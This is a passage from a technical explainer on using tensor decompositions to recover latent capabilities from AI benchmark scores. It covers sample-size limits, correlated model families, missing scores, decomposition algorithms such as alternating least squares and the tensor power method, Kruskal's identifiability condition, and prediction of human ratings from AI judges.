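| SWE-bench Verified (models with scaffolds) | 134 | 0.21 |
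| LiveBench | 195 | 0.18 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 4,287 | 0.04 |

More models than this have overall scores, but a design with twelve benchmarks can use only models with scores on all twelve. The data behind Epoch's index covered 179 models, but about four fifths of the scores were missing.

The Open LLM Leaderboard has enough models but too few benchmarks. Its six benchmarks make three groups of two, whose Kruskal ranks sum to at most 6. That is enough for two independent factors, but two correlated capabilities need three factors if each capability combines a shared general factor and a specific part. Researchers who wanted to use Hu's method on four or more correlated capabilities would probably have to run most of the tests themselves.

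### Models that are not independent

The standard errors also assume that each model is a separate draw from the population, but *AI Cartography* points out that many leaderboard entries are fine-tunes, merges or compressed versions of a few base models.

Suppose that 4,000 models belong to 100 families of 40, and that the scores of two models in the same family have a correlation of 0.8. For normal scores, the terms that determine skewness then have a correlation of 0.8³, or about 0.51. The formula that showed nine AI judges to be worth about two gives

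$$\frac{4000}{1+39\times0.51}\approx190$$

The standard error of skewness is therefore about 0.18, not 0.04. Adding more fine-tunes of the same base models would barely reduce it, because 100 families of any size are equivalent to at most 100/0.51, or about 195, independent models.

Large families also distort the results. If half of the entries came from one base model, that model's characteristics would strongly influence the loadings. Researchers can give each family equal weight and calculate standard errors by resampling whole families instead of single models. This makes the standard errors more accurate, but not smaller.

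### Missing scores and changing populations

Scores are rarely missing at random. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding problems. Newer models have results for all 1,055 problems, but some older ones have results for only 713 or 880. Newer models tend to be more capable, so an analyst who drops models with incomplete results removes mostly weaker ones.

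This can change the skewness on which Hu's method depends. Suppose again that a fifth of models have a skill. If half of the models that lack it drop out, a third of the remaining models have it, and its skewness falls from 1.5 to 0.71. If three quarters drop out, half of the remaining models have it, so its skewness is zero and the skill disappears from the array.

One could instead calculate each average product from all the models that have those three scores. But then each entry in the array describes a different population, and there may be no single set of factors that fits them all.

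Pooling models from several years would enlarge the sample, but the loadings may change from year to year. Percentage scores flatten out near 100%, so an easy benchmark loses most of its loading as models improve, while a harder one in the same group may gain. Even with each score measured relative to its year's average, pooling two years mixes two arrays with different loadings, and the mixture can need up to twice as many components as one year's array.

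Some benchmarks replace their questions, and Stanford AIMS Lab notes that abilities estimated from different sets of questions are not comparable without equating, which means putting them on a common scale. One way to do this is to give both sets to some of the same models.

### Algorithms for noisy arrays

*Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) describes the general strategy, called the method of moments. One calculates averages from the data and then looks for hidden quantities that would produce similar averages. For Hu's array, this means finding a sum of a few components that comes close to the observed entries. Alternating least squares is a common way to do this:

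1. Choose the number of components and fill the three loading matrices with random numbers.
2. Hold the matrices for groups 2 and 3 fixed. The array now depends on the first matrix in a straight line, so ordinary least squares gives the best values for it.
3. Do the same for the second matrix and then for the third.
4. Repeat until the fit stops improving.

The procedure never makes the fit worse, but it can settle on a poor solution, so researchers run it from many starting points and keep the best result. It can look for more factors than there are benchmarks in a group, but it is not guaranteed to find them.

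Simultaneous diagonalisation needs no starting point, but noise can ruin it when two eigenvalues are close. In the small example that introduced the method, the eigenvalues were 1 and 2, and one column of $A$ was (1, 0). An error of 0.05 in the bottom left entry of $T_2T_1^{-1}$ changes that column to about (1, −0.05). If the eigenvalues were 1 and 1.1, the same error would change it to about (1, −0.37), and with an error of −0.05 the matrix would have no real eigenvectors.

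Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models*, analyse an alternative, the tensor power method:

1. Use covariances to change the coordinates so that the components' vectors are at right angles and have length 1. This step is called whitening.
2. Start with a random vector $\theta$. Multiply the array by $\theta$ along two of its indices, which leaves a new vector, and rescale this to length 1.
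3. Repeat step 2 until the vector settles on one component.
4. Try other random starts and keep the strongest component found.
5. Subtract that component from the array and look for the next.

The repetition works because each round squares a component's weight relative to the strongest one. If the second-strongest component starts with 83% of the weight of the strongest, it has 69% after one round, 48% after two and 0.3% after five.

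Anandkumar and colleagues also prove that if noise changes the whitened array by at most $\varepsilon$ in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, then with high probability the error in each recovered vector is at most $8\varepsilon/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the component. This bound is loose, since it allows an error of about 31 degrees for $\lambda=1.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. But the bound does not get worse with each subtraction, or when two components are equally strong.

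Whitening requires each group to have at least as many benchmarks as factors, so this version cannot find five factors with three groups of four benchmarks. *Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods* (2014) uses a version that updates a separate vector for each index in turn, which amounts to alternating least squares with one component. The method in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (Kothari, Moitra and Wein, 2024) can find almost twice as many components as rows in large, typical arrays, but the paper leaves its robustness to noise for future work.

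### Nearly proportional loadings

No algorithm can make up for benchmarks that barely distinguish two capabilities. Suppose each group contains two benchmarks, both with a loading of 1 on reasoning, but with loadings of 1 and 1.1 on coding. Subtracting one score from the other cancels reasoning and leaves 0.1 times coding, plus error. The average product of three such differences, one from each group, contains only 0.1³ = 0.001 times coding's third moment. If the loadings on coding were 0 and 1, it would contain the whole third moment.

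If most of the noise comes from the benchmarks' errors, the noise is about the same in both cases, so estimating coding's third moment equally precisely would take a million times as many models. If only one group had nearly proportional loadings, it would take a hundred times as many.

Kruskal's theorem does not reflect this difference, because loadings of (1, 1) and (1, 1.1) have the same Kruskal rank as (1, 0) and (0, 1). *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) therefore defines a stricter rank. It counts a set of columns as independent only if every weighted sum of them whose squared weights add up to 1 has a length of at least $1/\tau$. The columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) meet this condition with $\tau=1$, while (1, 1) and (1, 1.1) meet it only if $\tau$ is at least about 21.

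If the stricter ranks satisfy Kruskal's condition, any loadings of limited size that nearly reproduce the array must be close to the true ones. Bhaskara and colleagues prove that the required precision grows only as a fixed power of $\tau$, the number of factors and the sizes of the groups. An obvious adaptation of Kruskal's proof would lose accuracy at every step and could require exponentially large samples.

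### Choosing the number of factors

If the array is exact, one can choose the smallest number of components that reproduces it. But extra components almost always improve the fit to a noisy array, because they can fit the noise. A better test is to decompose the array from one half of the model families and check how well the result predicts the array from the other half. Components that reflect real factors should also reappear when one swaps the halves.

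Fitting too few factors distorts the ones that are fitted. In the earlier example of a leak that reached all three groups, benchmarks A and B had equal loadings on the capability, and only A's questions had leaked. Fitting a single factor to that array by least squares makes A's loading seem about 9% larger than B's. Adding the second factor corrects the first, whereas adding a component in PCA leaves the earlier components unchanged.

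If too many factors are chosen, the solution may not be unique. Three groups of four benchmarks can satisfy Kruskal's condition with five factors but not with six. Extra components can also become very large and nearly cancel each other, because some arrays have no best approximation with a given number of components, as Bhaskara and colleagues note. Limiting the size of the loadings prevents this, but the solution may then depend on the limit.

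### How quickly the estimates improve

For AI judges, Zhao and colleagues prove how the number of answers needed grows in the version of CARE that sorts answers into four hidden classes. The theorem assumes that the three groups of judges are independent within each class. Apart from a logarithmic term, the number of answers needed is proportional to the number of judges. That number increases 64-fold if the standard deviation of the judges' noise doubles, and fourfold if either the share of answers in the rarest class or the gap between the components halves. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so it does not give an actual number.

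Once the sample is large enough, four times as many answers halve the guaranteed error. Averages such as covariances and third moments improve at the same rate, but estimates of a whole distribution from Kotlarski's identity can improve far more slowly. The identity divides by the characteristic function of a score, which must be estimated with an error of roughly $1/\sqrt n$. For a normal score with variance $\sigma^2$, the true value is $e^{-\sigma^2t^2/2}$, which falls below that error when $t$ exceeds

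$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln n}}{\sigma}$$

Beyond that point, the calculation mostly divides by noise. For a capability with variance 1 and an error with variance 0.5, the limit on $t$ is about 1.9 with 200 models and 2.4 with 4,000. Larger values of $t$ describe finer detail, so twenty times as many models reveal detail only about a fifth smaller. Halving the size of the detail visible with 200 models would take 200⁴, or about 1.6 billion, models. A few hundred models can give a fair estimate of how widely a capability varies, but they usually cannot show whether the distribution has one peak or two close together.

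### Prediction without recovery

If the aim is to predict scores, one can often manage with far fewer models. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, use a CP decomposition to predict how people would rate AI models' answers. Their array has one index for the AI model, one for the prompt and one for the rater, which can be a person or an AI judge. Each entry is the model's capability on that prompt as that rater perceives it:

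$$\Psi_{mpr}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Theta_{ml}A_{pl}\Gamma_{rl}$$

Here $\Theta_{ml}$ is model $m$'s proficiency in skill $l$, $A_{pl}$ is how much prompt $p$ requires that skill, and $\Gamma_{rl}$ is how much rater $r$ responds to it. Another formula converts each capability into probabilities for the possible ratings.

Maia Polo and colleagues first fitted the array to many ratings by AI judges. They then kept the models' and prompts' numbers fixed and used a small set of human ratings to learn how people weigh the skills. On three benchmarks, with four to ten AI models each, this method predicted human preferences better than methods that used human ratings alone. It also gave good predictions for models whose human ratings the researchers had withheld.

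The method works with four models because the array contains the capabilities themselves, not averages over a population of models. The skills therefore do not have to be skewed or independent. But the method assumes that raters differ only in how they weigh the same skills and where they set the boundaries between ratings.

The researchers used ten skills because that number predicted reasonably well, and they did not try to identify them. Different sets of skills can give the same array and therefore the same predictions. The researchers proved that the skills would be identified under extra conditions, including Kruskal's. BigGen Bench has four AI models, 695 prompts and 15 AI judges, so with ten skills the three Kruskal ranks could be as high as 4, 10 and 10. Their sum would be 24, which is above the 22 that Kruskal's condition requires for ten skills. Identification may therefore be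 possible there, but the researchers saw no practical benefit in imposing the conditions.

Prediction can also work despite shared errors that would prevent recovery. In a simulation, Maia Polo and colleagues gave 20 judges a common bias. They could still predict human preferences well as long as the judges differed enough from one another, even when the judges' criteria were the opposite of people's, because they could use human ratings to reweight or reverse what the judges measured. The prediction error grew substantially only when the judges were nearly identical and their criteria differed from people's in some way other than a simple reversal.

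Treating the learned skills as exact made the results look too certain. In simulations with 500 prompts and 500 human ratings, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 85% to 92% of the time. Refitting everything on simulated data gave intervals that were typically 19% wider and contained the true value 93% to 99% of the time. Using estimated loadings in Kotlarski's identity raises the same problem, because errors in the loadings carry over to the estimated distribution.

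### Answers or questions as units

Another way to get a larger sample is to treat answers, rather than models, as the units. Twenty models that each answer 200 questions produce 4,000 answers. If AI judges are the channels, as in CARE, the factors are properties of answers, such as quality or wordiness. The method then estimates each judge's loadings and the distribution of these properties across answers. To learn about the models, one would have to compare the average quality of their answers. The 4,000 answers are also not independent, since many share a model or a question.

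If the questions are the units, the AI models become the channels. MMLU-Pro has 12,257 questions, so the standard error of skewness would be only about 0.02 if the questions were independent. A factor would be a property that makes some questions harder than others, such as the number of reasoning steps. A loading would measure how strongly that property affects a model's results, and a model's loadings could form a useful profile of its strengths and weaknesses.

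But the method would need three groups of models whose errors are unrelated, and even models from different developers often make the same mistakes. The recovered distribution would also describe the benchmark, not AI capabilities in general. Adding a thousand easy questions would change the distribution's skewness even if the models stayed the same.
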